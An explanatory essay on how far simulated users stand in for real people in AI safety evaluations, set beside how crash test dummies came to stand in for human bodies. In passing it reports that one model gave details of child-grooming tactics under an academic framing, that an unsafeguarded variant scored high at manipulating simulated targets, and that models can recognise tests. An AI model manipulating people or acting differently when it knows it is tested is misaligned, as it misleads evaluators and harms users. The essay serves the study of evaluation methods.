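# How Valid Are Simulated Humans as Proxies in AI Safety Evaluations?

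## What are simulated humans, and where do AI safety evaluations use them?

A simulated human is anything that takes a person's place in a safety test, such as a crash test dummy. AI developers mostly use language models for this. One model writes messages as a customer, a patient or a would-be criminal, and the tested model answers them. Companies report the results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a new model. Researchers build similar tests into benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. How well the results apply to real people depends on how closely the simulated human behaves like them in the ways that affect the outcome.

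Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of a single language model, describes one such test, which covers conversations about suicide and self-harm. Policy experts at the company specify a user's persona (who the person is), objectives and tactics. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, then writes that user's messages turn by turn, and Anthropic scores each whole conversation against a rubric. The new model behaved appropriately throughout in 60% of conversations (±14 points) without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a product places before every conversation, and in 94% (±7 points) with the system prompt of Anthropic's consumer product, claude.ai.

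The second figure comes from conversations that experts designed, not a sample of real ones, so it does not mean that 94 of every 100 people in distress who turn to claude.ai get an appropriate response. The margin of error covers chance variation among conversations of this kind, but not any difference between what Opus 4.6 writes and what a suicidal person would write. Anthropic also ran the test without some of the safeguards used in deployment, such as real-time monitoring. The rate among real people could be higher or lower than 94%, and there is no way to tell which from the score.

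### Kinds of stand-in

In that test, Opus 4.6 serves as a simulated user, a language model instructed to write the user's side of a conversation. Evaluators usually make one by prompting a general-purpose model with a description of a person and a goal, without changing the model itself. *T1-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of booking, cancellation and similar service tasks, works this way and needs no human while it runs. Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) applied the method to speech, using simulated callers with different accents and realistic background audio. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the practice has also spread to software engineering, clinical diagnosis and social interaction.

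A general-purpose assistant is an odd choice to play a user, since developers train it to be clear, patient and helpful, and a worried customer may be none of these. Some researchers therefore fine-tune a model (train it further) to write as users do, sometimes on real people's messages to chatbots. So far this has not solved the problem. When Zhou and colleagues compared simulated users with 451 real people, all four specialized models they tested resembled the people less than the best prompted models did. One of the four, UserLM-8B, sometimes left the user role and introduced itself as the customer service agent.

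A simulated victim is a simulated user whose role is to be persuaded, deceived or harmed. Evaluators score what happens to the victim, whereas with an ordinary simulated user they score how the tested model responds to the user's pressure. A victim that is more or less gullible than a real person therefore directly distorts the result. Anthropic faced this problem in its test of influence campaigns, in which a model tries to sway simulated targets. A variant of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that the company associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, partly because scores seemed to have reached the test's ceiling and partly because the targets were not human.

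Fixed scripts are simpler than simulated humans. In its single-turn tests, Anthropic sends the model prepared requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages and scores its one reply to each. A script is the same every time, so it can't reproduce how a person might press a point or change their mind in response to the model. Some scripts come from real people. In September 2026, OpenAI reported testing its GPT-6 Astra model on difficult requests drawn from actual use. The wording of these requests is authentic, but the people who wrote them can't react to the new model's answers.

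The last kind of stand-in is a person playing a part. Many companies pay people to do red teaming, deliberately probing a system for harmful behavior, and researchers recruit volunteers to act as customers or patients. These testers type, misread and lose patience like anyone else, but they act on assigned goals rather than their own. For example, one participant in the study by Zhou and colleagues was assigned to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and presumably did not want to take it.

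The most obvious reason to use a language model in place of people is that it saves money and time. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025) report that the simulated user in *τ-bench*, a customer-service benchmark, cost about 23 cents per conversation. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) gave tasks from the same benchmark to real people. They had to recruit participants in four countries and allowed 35 to 40 minutes for four conversations. Simulations are also quick to repeat. A developer can run the same customer with the same complaint eight times in an afternoon, and again next year with a new model, whereas a human participant would remember the first conversation.

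Evaluators also use simulated humans for ethical reasons. It would be irresponsible to expose suicidal people to an untested model to find out whether it harms them. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes the same motive in social science, where some researchers propose language models as substitutes for participants in ethically risky experiments and for groups that are hard to recruit. However, data from real people are scarcest where this ethical argument is strongest, and evaluators need those data to check whether simulated humans are good substitutes.

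### The simulation loop

Nearly all tests with a simulated user follow the same sequence. τ-bench is a clear example because its design is public, including the individual tasks. The benchmark comes from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. The tested model acts as an agent for an online shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks).

The loop begins with a persona and a goal, both hidden from the tested model. In one of the shop tasks, the simulated user plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop will do only one of these things, Mei prefers whichever saves the most money, but wants to hear both amounts. The instruction also describes Mei as in debt, sad today, and very brief. The tested model has the shop's policy and software tools for reading and changing the order database, and must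 find out the rest by asking.

The simulated user writes the first message, and the two sides then take turns. Before each of its messages, the simulated user receives its instruction and the conversation so far, but it never sees the tested model's database operations. Yao and colleagues set the simulated user to vary its wording at random and the tested model to vary as little as possible, so two runs of the same task start from the same facts but take different paths. In one airline task, a customer called Mia Li asks to change a basic economy ticket. The policy forbids changes but allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, so the tested model has to refuse the change and offer to cancel and rebook.

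The conversation ends when the simulated user writes a stop signal. Yao and colleagues also cap the tested model at 30 actions, counting both messages and tool calls.

Once the conversation ends, τ-bench scores it by a rule, r = r_action × r_output. Each part is 0 or 1, so a conversation passes only if both are 1. The first part is 1 if the database ends up identical to the one correct final state. For Mei Davis, this means that the tested model returned the water bottle from the right order, with the refund going to the right credit card, and changed nothing else. The second part is 1 if the tested model's messages contain the required information, here the strings "54.04" and "41.64". Yao and colleagues concede that a pass does not guarantee good service, since a model could issue the return without asking the customer to confirm it, which the policy forbids.

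One success may be luck, so the benchmark also measures consistency with pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. If a model succeeds in c of n trials, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. The benchmark averages this estimate over all tasks. With six successes in eight trials, pass^1 is 0.75 and pass^2 is 15/28, or about 0.54. GPT-4o, the best model Yao and colleagues tested, passed 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt but fewer than 25% on all eight attempts. The result and the model are old, but the measure is still useful wherever an occasional failure does serious damage.

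The scoring rule works only if each task has exactly one correct outcome, so Yao and colleagues drafted an instruction for the simulated user, ran it, read the conversation and rewrote the instruction until they saw no ambiguity left. The resulting customers know what they want, down to the payment method, unlike many real customers. Yao and colleagues also looked for mistakes by the simulated user, and traced no more than 4% of a sample of failed airline conversations to them. This suggests that the simulated user usually follows its instruction, but it is little evidence of realism, because a simulated user can follow its instruction exactly and still behave unlike any real customer.

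Errors can also come from the tasks and their grading. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks lists known faults in the grading or specification of 24 of the 50, such as incorrect answer keys. In March 2026, Sierra released a new version, τ³-bench, with corrections to existing tasks and new tests of voice conversation and document search.

Most safety tests have no database to compare. Deciding whether a reply to a person in crisis was appropriate takes judgment, and evaluators with thousands of conversations to score often delegate it to a judge model, a language model that scores the text against a rubric. For an October 2025 addendum on sensitive conversations, OpenAI used grading models to check whether replies broke its content policies. A test with both a simulated user and a judge model has stand-ins for both the user and the human grader, and either can be wrong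 while the other is right.

### Reliability, validity and calibration

Four properties of a stand-in are easy to confuse, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

A test is reliable if it gives about the same result when something irrelevant changes. Seshadri and colleagues, who call this robustness, kept the tested model fixed on τ-bench's shop tasks and changed only the model that simulated the user. The success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the user and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who switched simulators between two releases could mistake a difference of that size for an improvement in the model.

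A simulated human has face validity if it looks realistic to informed judges. For example, simulated callers have face validity if experienced call-center supervisors read fifty transcripts and cannot pick them out. Hullman and colleagues found many studies that offer this kind of evidence, including versions of the Turing test, in which raters try to tell human responses from machine ones. Such evidence is useful and easy to collect. But the supervisors judge how the callers sound, and a simulated caller can sound realistic yet give up on a refund far sooner or later than a real one would.

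Predictive validity means that results with the stand-in predict results with real people. If simulated users find model A safer than model B, and a later trial with people finds the same, that is a small piece of evidence for predictive validity. Both missed effects and false alarms count against it. Hullman and colleagues cite a replication of 156 published experiments in which language models replaced the participants. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects that the original studies had found in people, but they also showed statistically significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none.

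Calibration is stricter, because it concerns the size of the rates and not merely their order. Seshadri and colleagues measure it by sorting tasks into groups by difficulty, taking the gap between the success rates with simulated and with real users in each group, and averaging the gaps:

calibration error = Σ wᵢ · |sᵢ(human) − sᵢ(simulated)|

Here sᵢ is the success rate in group i, and wᵢ is that group's share of the conversations with people. For example, with two groups of equal size, the tested model might succeed on easy tasks with 90% of simulated users and 80% of real ones, and on hard tasks with 20% and 30%. Both overall averages are 55%, so comparing them would show perfect agreement, but the calibration error is 10 points.

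### Four claims

Whether a simulated human is good enough depends on what evaluators want to conclude. They use safety tests to support four claims, each of which requires a better simulation than the one before.

**A single conversation can show that a failure exists.** Anthropic's reviewers found that in some simulated conversations Mythos 5.1 accepted an academic or protective framing and gave specific details of the tactics abusers use to groom children. The model produced that text regardless of who or what wrote the earlier messages, so the simulated user's realism hardly matters as long as a person could have sent something similar. People are more likely to disagree about what counts as a failure. Anthropic argued that the same details appear in protective literature and would give an abuser no meaningful help.

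Developers frequently claim that **one model fails more often than another**. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that in multi-turn tests it did better than its predecessor in conversations about biological weapons and worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. Such comparisons can hold even if the simulated users are unrealistic, so long as their faults affect both models about equally. But a simulated user who explains everything in the first message will give an unfair advantage to a model that is bad at asking questions. Sampling error can also undermine a comparison, however realistic the simulated users are. On the suicide and self-harm test, without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored 60% and its predecessor Mythos 5 scored 54%, each with a margin of error of 14 points.

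**Failures occur at a given rate among real people.** This claim requires calibration and an estimate of how often each kind of person uses the model. To get the overall rate, multiply each kind of conversation's share of real use by the failure rate with real people in those conversations, then add the results. Suppose that one conversation in a thousand involves a user in crisis and that the model fails 6% of those users. It then fails a user in crisis in 6 of every 100,000 conversations. A simulated test can at best estimate the 6%, and the share of conversations that involve a user in crisis has to come from records of actual use. Hullman and colleagues similarly conclude that in behavioral science, resemblance between models and people in one setting may justify exploratory work in another, but a confirmatory result needs human data from the study itself, with a statistical adjustment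 for the simulation's errors.

Even an accurate failure rate does not establish that a system is safe to release. Someone must also decide how bad each failure is, how much the safeguards around the model would catch, and how much remaining harm is acceptable, and must consider situations that nobody thought to simulate. In September 2026 OpenAI revised the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh it alongside the known failures, the limits of monitoring and the evidence that the model can recognize a test. Zhou and colleagues make a narrower point to developers of customer-service agents, that doing well with a simulator shows only that an agent can handle that simulator.

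## How did crash test dummies come to count as evidence about human injury?

Car-safety engineers face the same difficulty, since a test crash directly shows only what happens to a dummy. A crash test dummy is a body-shaped instrument with sensors in its head, neck, chest and legs. It doesn't bleed, and engineers build it to survive repeated crashes, so they need other evidence to infer human injuries from its readings. They have been collecting that evidence since the late 1930s, much of it from experiments on dead bodies.

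US regulators trust dummy readings enough to base legal requirements on them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 208; Occupant crash protection* is meant to reduce deaths and injuries, but it requires carmakers to meet limits on the forces and accelerations in dummies. Meeting those limits is evidence about people only if the readings track human injury.

### Cadavers, volunteers and the first dummies

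Wayne State University in Detroit was the first institution to study seriously what a high-speed collision does to a human body. Its researchers began by dropping steel balls on the skulls of cadavers, and whole cadavers down unused elevator shafts onto steel plates. These tests showed roughly how much force a body can take. But no two cadavers are alike, and researchers can break each bone only once, so they could not use them to compare two dashboards fairly.

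Volunteers supplied data on living bodies. In 1954 John Paul Stapp, a US Air Force colonel, rode a rocket sled at over 1,000 km/h and stopped in 1.4 seconds. Lawrence Patrick, a professor at Wayne State, rode a sled about 400 times and let a heavy pendulum strike his chest. Such experiments have to stop short of the serious injuries that safety tests are meant to predict.

Researchers also used anesthetized animals, including pigs, to study injuries that they could not study in volunteers. Major carmakers stopped testing on live animals in the 1990s, but some of the data are still in use. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that regulates car safety, also crash-tests new cars and publishes star ratings. NHTSA's *Consumer Information; New Car Assessment Program* (2008) gives the formulas behind the ratings, and the formula for neck injury comes from paired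 tests of pigs and dummies.

The first crash test dummies were made for aircraft. In 1949 the inventor Samuel Alderson created Sierra Sam to test ejection seats. It was taller and heavier than 95% of men. Alderson later built dummies for carmakers, but General Motors found these and a competing model inadequate, so it combined their best features in Hybrid I (1971). Hybrid I and its successor, Hybrid II, had the size and weight of an average man but were too crude for much beyond testing seat belts.

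Hybrid III followed in 1976. One of its developers was Harold Mertz, a former student of Patrick's. It weighs about 77 kg and would be about 175 cm tall if it stood upright, and its neck bends more like a human neck than its predecessors' did. US regulators added it to their list of official test dummies in 1986. Fifty years after its introduction, Hybrid III is still used in frontal crash tests, along with smaller and larger versions.

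### Making a dummy respond like a body

To make a dummy's chest respond like a person's, engineers first strike the chests of several cadavers with the same pendulum at the same speed, and record the force and how far each chest compresses. The results differ from body to body, so the engineers draw a band, called a response corridor, around the average. They then strike the dummy in the same way and adjust its parts until its response falls inside the corridor.

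The closeness of the match is called the dummy's biofidelity, and it has little to do with appearance. A dummy could have a lifelike face and skin and still be useless for predicting broken ribs. NHTSA (2025) describes the ribs of the small female Hybrid III as six bands of spring steel, each with a layer of damping material bonded to it. They look nothing like human ribs, but their biofidelity depends on how far they bend and how quickly they spring back.

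NHTSA scores biofidelity by roughly how far a dummy's response lies from the average body's, relative to the spread among the bodies. Lower scores are better, and the target is below 2. *NHTSA's THOR-05F Development Update* (Hutter, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2026) gives the small female Hybrid III a score of 1.8 for the head but 4.3 for the chest, a difference that a single verdict on whether the dummy is "realistic" would hide. The corridors, which are the ranges of human response that dummies are compared with, are also uncertain, since the two sets used for the chest came from only six and seven bodies.

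A dummy can score poorly partly because it also has to be durable. A chest that gives way as easily as a human one is easier to damage, and Hutter and colleagues describe biofidelity and durability as often competing priorities. Engineers can still use a dummy whose chest compresses less than a cadaver's in the same crash to predict injury, if they know about the difference and allow for it when they convert the dummy's reading into a risk.

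### From a reading to a probability of injury

A dummy's head contains accelerometers, which record how sharply it speeds up or slows down from moment to moment. To turn that record into a single number, engineers calculate the Head Injury Criterion, or HIC:

HIC = max { (t₂ − t₁) · [ 1/(t₂ − t₁) · ∫ a(t) dt ]^2.5 }, with the integral running from t₁ to t₂

Here a(t) is the head's acceleration in multiples of gravity (g), and t₁ and t₂ are the start and end of a time window, in seconds. The square brackets contain the average acceleration within the window. Engineers compute the formula for every window up to 15 milliseconds long and keep the highest result.

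Suppose a head slows at a constant 80 g for 12 milliseconds. The HIC is highest when calculated over the full 12 milliseconds. Raising 80 to the power of 2.5 gives about 57,243, and multiplying that by 0.012 seconds gives a HIC of about 687, which just passes the US limit of 700. At 81 g, the HIC would be about 709, and the head would fail.

Because of the exponent, a short, hard blow gets a much higher HIC than a long, gentle one. Halving the acceleration and doubling its duration gives the same change in speed but a HIC of only 152. Padding and airbags therefore greatly reduce the score by spreading the same change in speed over more time.

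NHTSA reports a December 2012 test in which a barrier moving at 90 km/h struck a car at an angle. The driver dummy's head injury criterion (HIC) was 584. The dummy's chest compressed by 45 mm, against a limit of 63 mm.

A HIC of 687 means little until someone relates it to injuries. An injury risk curve does this by giving the probability of an injury of some severity for each reading. Researchers grade severity on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, on which 1 is minor, 3 is serious and 6 is the maximum. For head injuries of grade 3 or worse, NHTSA uses this curve:

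P = Φ[ (ln HIC − 7.45231) / 0.73998 ]

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. The risk is 10.7% at a HIC of 687 and 11.2% at a HIC of 700. The two heads in the example, at 80 and 81 g, therefore face almost the same risk even though one passes and the other fails. The limit reflects a decision about how much risk to accept, and injuries can also occur below it.

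The chest curve has a more complicated origin. A team led by the researcher Laituri started from published experiments in which cadavers rode on crash sleds, and related chest compression to the injuries that the bodies suffered. A dummy's chest does not compress exactly as a cadaver's does, so the team also worked out a conversion between the two under similar impacts. They then compared the predicted risks with injuries in real frontal crashes. NHTSA adopted their curve for the average-sized male Hybrid III:

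P = 1 / (1 + e^(12.597 − 0.05861 · age − 1.568 · D^0.4612))

D is the compression of the dummy's chest in millimeters. NHTSA sets the age at 35, roughly the average age of drivers. When D is 40 mm, the exponent of e is about 1.95, and the risk of a serious chest injury is 12.4%.

For the small female dummy, NHTSA keeps the same curve but divides D by 0.817, the ratio of a small woman's chest depth to an average man's. A compression of 40 mm then counts as 49 mm, and the risk is 24.8%. The same reading implies twice the risk in the smaller dummy because 40 mm is a larger part of a shallower chest. This adjustment is plausible, but NHTSA based it on body measurements rather than fitting a separate curve to injuries in small women.

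With a risk for each body region, NHTSA calculates the chance of at least one injury in a frontal crash:

P(joint) = 1 − (1 − P(head)) · (1 − P(neck)) · (1 − P(chest)) · (1 − P(femur))

The formula treats injuries to different regions as independent, although a crash violent enough to injure the head is presumably more likely than average to injure the chest too. The individual curves also have flaws. NHTSA replaced an early side-impact chest curve that gave some risk of injury even when the ribs had not moved. The neck curve has the same flaw, giving a 3.8% risk of injury with no load on the neck.

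NHTSA calculates that even a car whose readings were all 20% below the legal limits would have a joint risk of 52.1% in the ratings test, a head-on crash into a barrier at 35 mph. The chest accounts for much of this risk. The male chest curve gives a risk of 51% at the limit of 63 mm, while the head curve gives 11% at its limit. New cars generally do much better than the law requires. In ratings tests, the average risk to the driver fell from 30% for 1995 models to 15% for 2008 models.

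### When two copies of a dummy differ

Everything so far assumes that one Hybrid III responds like another. Laboratories use many copies, and their parts wear out, so regulators require each dummy to pass a set of simple certification tests. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 572—Anthropomorphic Test Devices* (2020) specifies these tests for the average-sized male. Technicians drop the head 14.8 inches (38 cm) onto a steel plate, and its peak acceleration must be between 225 and 275 g. They swing a 51.5-pound (23 kg) pendulum into the chest at 22 feet per second (6.7 m/s), and the breastbone must move 68 ± 4.6 mm toward the spine. They must keep the ribs between 69 and 72 °F throughout the chest test, and wait at least three hours before dropping the same head again.

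Even these tolerances leave some uncertainty. The chest tolerance is about 7% either way. If dummies differed by the same proportion in a crash, a chest that should compress by 40 mm could compress by 37.3 to 42.7 mm. The estimated injury risk for the male dummy would then range from 9.8% to 15.6%.

Certification also shows only that dummies produce results similar to one another's. For a new small female dummy, Hutter and colleagues set the limits at 10% above and below the dummies' own average. If every dummy's chest were too stiff in the same way, all of them could pass, so engineers also need biofidelity tests. In the terms used earlier for simulated users, certification checks reliability but provides little evidence of validity.

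A rule that NHTSA issued in January 2025 shows how small differences between copies of a dummy can affect results. It concerns the small female Hybrid III's chest jacket, a zippered vinyl vest with foam inside to represent flesh, including breasts. NHTSA added this dummy to its regulations in 2000, and none of the jackets that manufacturers produced afterward met the official specification, partly because its two sheets of drawings gave inconsistent positions for the breasts.

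Two companies, FTSS and Denton, made dummies whose jackets had slightly different shapes. In 2003 FTSS asked NHTSA to change the specification to match its own product. NHTSA refused, saying the differences had no significant effect as long as the seat belt was in the right place. An association of carmakers and Transport Canada, the Canadian transport department, then found that dummies from the two companies did perform differently in the kinds of tests the law requires. The jacket's shape affected where the belt lay across the chest, and therefore how far the chest compressed.

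From 2006, NHTSA dealt with this by testing each car with whichever brand of jacket its manufacturer had used. This was fair to the manufacturer, because a car could not fail merely because the government had used a different jacket. But two cars subject to the same legal limit could now be tested with different jackets, which could account for some of the difference in their scores. Switching the model that plays the customer in τ-bench causes the same problem.

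A common design became available in 2013, after the two companies had merged. Carmakers petitioned NHTSA to adopt it in 2014, and the rule took effect in February 2025, a quarter of a century after the dummy entered the regulations. NHTSA added its own measurements, including some that technicians take with the jacket zipped onto a dummy. It found that how technicians fitted the jacket affected the measurements more than whether they used calipers or a digital arm.

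The same rule fixed a fault in the spine box, the dummy's steel backbone. Repeated crashes loosened six screws, which then rattled, and the accelerometers in the chest picked up the vibration. An engineer who didn't know about the screws could have mistaken that part of the signal for an effect of the crash. Laboratories had known about the fault since the mid-2000s and had been taking the dummy apart to tighten the screws by hand. The new design holds the screws in place with plates, and NHTSA found that it removed the noise without otherwise changing the dummy's response.

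Even when dummies wear identical jackets, the position of the belt can distort the results. Hybrid III measures chest compression at a single point, so the reading is lower if the belt presses somewhere else. In a paper on the US ratings tests, the crash researcher Digges cites an estimate that placing the shoulder belt properly would raise the measured compression by 49%. For the male dummy, that would raise a reading of 40 mm to about 60 mm and the risk from 12% to 45%. A test with a misplaced belt could therefore greatly underestimate the danger even if the dummy worked perfectly and the risk curve was correct.

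### Where the readings stop being evidence

Engineers designed and tested Hybrid III for frontal crashes. They checked its head, neck, chest and knees separately, in a limited number of experiments, each with one kind of impact at one speed. A chest that matches cadavers at 6.7 m/s may not match them at twice that speed, because human tissue and a dummy's damping material may stiffen at different rates. A good match in frontal impacts also does not imply a good match in side impacts.

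A risk curve converts a dummy's readings into a probability of injury, on the assumption that a dummy and a person in the same impact respond as they did in the original experiments. Without experiments in conditions similar to the crash being tested, there is no reason to believe this, so the readings are not even weak evidence about injury. An engineer can still put them into the curve and get a precise-looking percentage, and nothing in the calculation will show that it is unfounded.

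An injury risk curve made for one dummy may not be valid for another. In its technical report *Road vehicles*, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) provides side-impact risk curves for a dummy called WorldSID and warns that they are not appropriate for ES-2 and ES-2re, two other side-impact dummies. All three represent an average-sized man, but the same injury corresponds to different readings in each.

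Regulators apply HIC more broadly than the evidence behind it supports. HIC is based on experiments in which researchers repeatedly dropped embalmed cadavers onto their foreheads. That suits frontal crashes, but US and European regulators also apply HIC to side impacts. NHTSA acknowledges that this implicitly assumes the head tolerates a blow equally well from any direction. HIC also leaves out rotation, so a head that twists violently with little straight-line acceleration can get a good score even though the brain is in danger.

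The name of an injury risk curve can suggest that it covers more than it does. NHTSA's curve for the "knee-thigh-hip" region is based on 126 tests, only four of which produced a hip fracture. NHTSA says the curve represents knee and femur injuries, but a reader who saw only the name might conclude that a car with a good score protects the hip.

When NHTSA had no valid curve for a measurement, it sometimes left the measurement out. For the small female dummy in side crashes, it left out spine acceleration for this reason, and rib compression because the legal standard did not use it. That dummy's rating therefore covers only the head and pelvis. Leaving a measurement out is more honest than using a bad curve, but in the joint formula, omitting the chest and abdomen has the same effect as setting their risk to zero. A car could protect both poorly and lose no stars for it in that part of the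 test.

### Cadavers as a stand-in

Engineers mostly check crash test dummies against cadavers, which are an imperfect substitute for living people because they have no muscle tone. A driver who sees a crash coming may brace against the wheel and stiffen the neck, which changes how the body moves and where the forces go. Volunteers have working muscles, but researchers can test them only in mild impacts, and a volunteer on a sled knows what is about to happen. Engineers therefore have to infer how a living body would respond in a severe crash from data on living bodies in mild crashes and dead bodies in severe ones.

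A cadaver also can't lose consciousness, forget what happened or report pain. Researchers can look for fractures and torn tissue afterward, but not for a concussion that leaves no visible damage. Any dummy whose risk curves come only from cadavers has the same limitation, however good its sensors are.

Most donors were older men who died of natural causes, whereas people in crashes are of all ages. Older bones break more easily, so a curve fitted to these bodies without correction would exaggerate the danger to a young driver. This is why the chest formula includes age. For the same dummy in the same crash, with a chest compression of 40 mm, changing the age from 35 to 65 raises the estimated risk from 12.4% to 45%. A rating that assumes a 35-year-old therefore understates the risk to a retired driver.

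Children are even harder to represent. For legal and ethical reasons, researchers have had access to very few child cadavers, so the designers of child dummies relied largely on estimates. Evaluators who simulate people in crisis face a similar shortage of data. When they can compare their simulations with real people, those people are often paid participants, who are also an imperfect reference.

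Investigators can check predicted injuries without relying on cadavers by comparing them with the injuries of drivers and passengers in real crashes. NHTSA used this check when it chose the frontal chest curve. It rejected an earlier curve that ignored age and did not adequately reflect the risk in real crashes. NHTSA had no curve with such an adjustment for side crashes, so it used the curve for severe chest injuries (grade 4 or worse) to predict serious ones (grade 3 or worse). This lowers the predicted risk because severe injuries are rarer. The correction is crude, and NHTSA's notice gives no evidence that it is the right size.

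## Whom did crash test dummies leave out, and how was that discovered?

For decades the standard dummy in car-safety tests has represented a man of average size. Regulators later added a small female dummy, but it was a scaled-down version of the male one. Researchers learned from records of real crashes, not from the tests, that women were more likely than men to be hurt in similar crashes. They still disagree about how much of the difference comes from women's bodies and how much from the cars they drive.

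### Which bodies the official tests represent

NHTSA's *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research* (2026), a report to Congress, says that early work centered on a midsize man. Engineers then scaled that design up to a large man and down to a woman at the 5th percentile, smaller than about 95% of women. Dealership Guy's *Transportation Department debuts more accurate female crash test dummy* (2025) lists the small dummy at 4 feet 11 inches and 108 pounds (150 cm and 49 kg).

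Few women drivers are as small as the female dummy. In a sample of US crashes in *BMI and Risk of Serious Upper Body Injury Following Motor Vehicle Crashes*, the average female driver was 164 cm tall and weighed 68 kg, making her 14 cm taller and 19 kg heavier than the dummy. The average male driver was 179 cm tall and weighed 85 kg, within about 4 cm and 8 kg of the male Hybrid III.

NHTSA's star-rating tests also put the two dummies in different seats. The legal frontal tests require carmakers to pass with each dummy in both front seats. The star ratings had no female dummy until the 2011 model year, and since then their frontal test has had the male dummy in the driver's seat and the small female dummy beside it. In the ratings test where a moving barrier hits the car's side, the male dummy is again in the driver's seat and the female dummy is in the back. The only ratings test with the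 female dummy in the driver's seat is the one where the car slides sideways into a pole. Women in real crashes are usually driving. They were behind the wheel in 68% of cases in the national crash samples analyzed in *Sex-Based Differences in Odds of Motor Vehicle Crash Injury Outcomes*, an NHTSA study by Craig, Atwood and colleagues (2026).

If a seat belt and airbag protect both a very small woman and an average man, they will probably protect people of the sizes in between. That justifies testing with a very small female dummy only if women differ from men in size alone. The head of Humanetics, which makes crash test dummies and so has an interest in selling new ones, told NPR that a woman's pelvis is rounder and holds the seat belt differently. A smaller copy of a man's pelvis would not reproduce that difference.

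No official test uses a dummy of an average-sized woman. NHTSA says it is still collecting data to help it decide whether one is needed. It is also gathering data on women aged 70 and over and on women with a body mass index (BMI) of 30 or more, but for computer models of the body rather than physical dummies. About a fifth of the people in Craig and colleagues' samples had a BMI of at least 30, and according to NHTSA's summary of the study, they often had significantly higher injury risk, especially in frontal crashes. Risk also rose with age in every type of crash except rollovers.

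### Why the laboratory did not show the gap

Certification tests mainly compare copies of a dummy with one another, so they could not show that the small female dummy misrepresented women. The dummy's chest injury curve was not an independent check either, because NHTSA had scaled it from the average man's curve. If women's ribs break more easily than that scaling implies, a car can score well with the female dummy and still injure women, and testers could not detect the error from the results.

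Experiments on women's bodies could have exposed such an error, but engineers had few to draw on. Hutter and colleagues judged the upper chest of NHTSA's new female dummy against response corridors for a small woman. Those corridors came from tests on six female cadavers, reported in a November 2025 conference paper. For the lower chest, they still had to use corridors scaled down from men's.

Researchers can use injury records from real crashes to decide what to test in the laboratory, as one study of whiplash did. In *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests* (2026), Svensson tested seats from two cars, the Saab 9-3 and the Audi A4, because injury records showed that they protected men's and women's necks differently. Each seat went through simulated rear impacts at 16 km/h with a dummy of an average man and one of an average woman. The two dummies moved in noticeably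 different ways, so results with one were a poor guide to the other. Two seats are a very small sample, but official tests would not have prompted the comparison, because they use the average man to represent the average adult.

### What the crash records showed

The United States has kept a database of fatal road crashes since 1975. It has also surveyed a sample of crashes in which a vehicle was towed away. Technicians investigate about 4,000 of these a year and record details of the vehicles, the people in them and any injuries. Because the survey records each person's sex, researchers can use it to compare injuries to women and men, which they could not do with the dummies.

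In 2011 Bose, Segui-Gomez and Crandall compared male and female drivers in national crash data from 1998 to 2008. Among those wearing seat belts, women's odds of severe injury were 47% higher than men's (95% confidence interval 28% to 70%).

A University of Virginia team led by Jason Forman followed in 2019 with a study of frontal crashes between 1998 and 2015. According to MinnPost's *Women more likely to be injured in front-end car crashes, study finds* (2019), it covered 22,854 crashes and 31,254 people aged 13 to 97, about half of them women. Forman's team excluded anyone without a three-point belt and women more than three months pregnant. The University of Virginia reported that belted women had 73% greater odds of serious injury than belted men. The difference was largest in the legs. Craig and colleagues cite the study's finding that women had 3.8 times men's odds of an ankle injury.

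A raw comparison of injured men and women would be misleading, because they have different crashes. In the BMI study's sample, men drove heavier vehicles, crashed at higher speeds and were more often in rollovers, while more of the women wore belts. Some of these differences favor men and others favor women. Researchers therefore use logistic regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed:

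log[ p / (1 − p) ] = β₀ + β₁X₁ + … + βₖXₖ

Here p is the probability of a given injury, and p / (1 − p) is its odds. Each X is a fact about the crash, such as the change in the car's speed or whether the person wore a belt. If X₁ is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, then e raised to the power β₁ is the odds ratio, the number by which being a woman multiplies the odds of injury when the other Xs are equal.

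NHTSA's press release about the 2026 study gives odds ratios as percentage increases in risk. This slightly exaggerates the increases, because an odds ratio above 1 is larger than the corresponding ratio of risks. For example, if 6% of men in some kind of crash suffer an injury and the odds ratio for women is 1.46, then about 8.5% of comparable women suffer it, an increase of 42% rather than 46%. The two figures are close when an injury is rare and differ more as it becomes common.

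Forman's team controlled for crash severity, model year, age, BMI and height. The 73% figure compares a woman and a man of the same height and build, so women's shorter average height should not explain it. If the estimate is right, scaling down a male dummy could not have captured the difference.

Craig and colleagues did the broadest analysis so far. They combined national samples for 2000–2015 and 2017–2022, containing about 177,000 people, and analyzed everyone aged 13 or over, belted or not, in any seat. They ran 150 regressions, one for each of 25 injury outcomes in each of six crash categories. Besides sex, they considered 23 factors, including airbag deployment, seating position, vehicle type and the relative weight of the two vehicles.

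Women had significantly higher odds of injury in 39 of the 150 regressions, and men in none. With no real differences, chance would produce about four significant results in each direction. The results overlap because one crash category combines four of the others, but a split of 39 to 0 is still hard to explain by chance. In frontal crashes, women's odds of at least a moderate injury were 1.46 times men's (1.18 to 1.81). For at least a serious injury, the ratio was 1.16 and not statistically significant.

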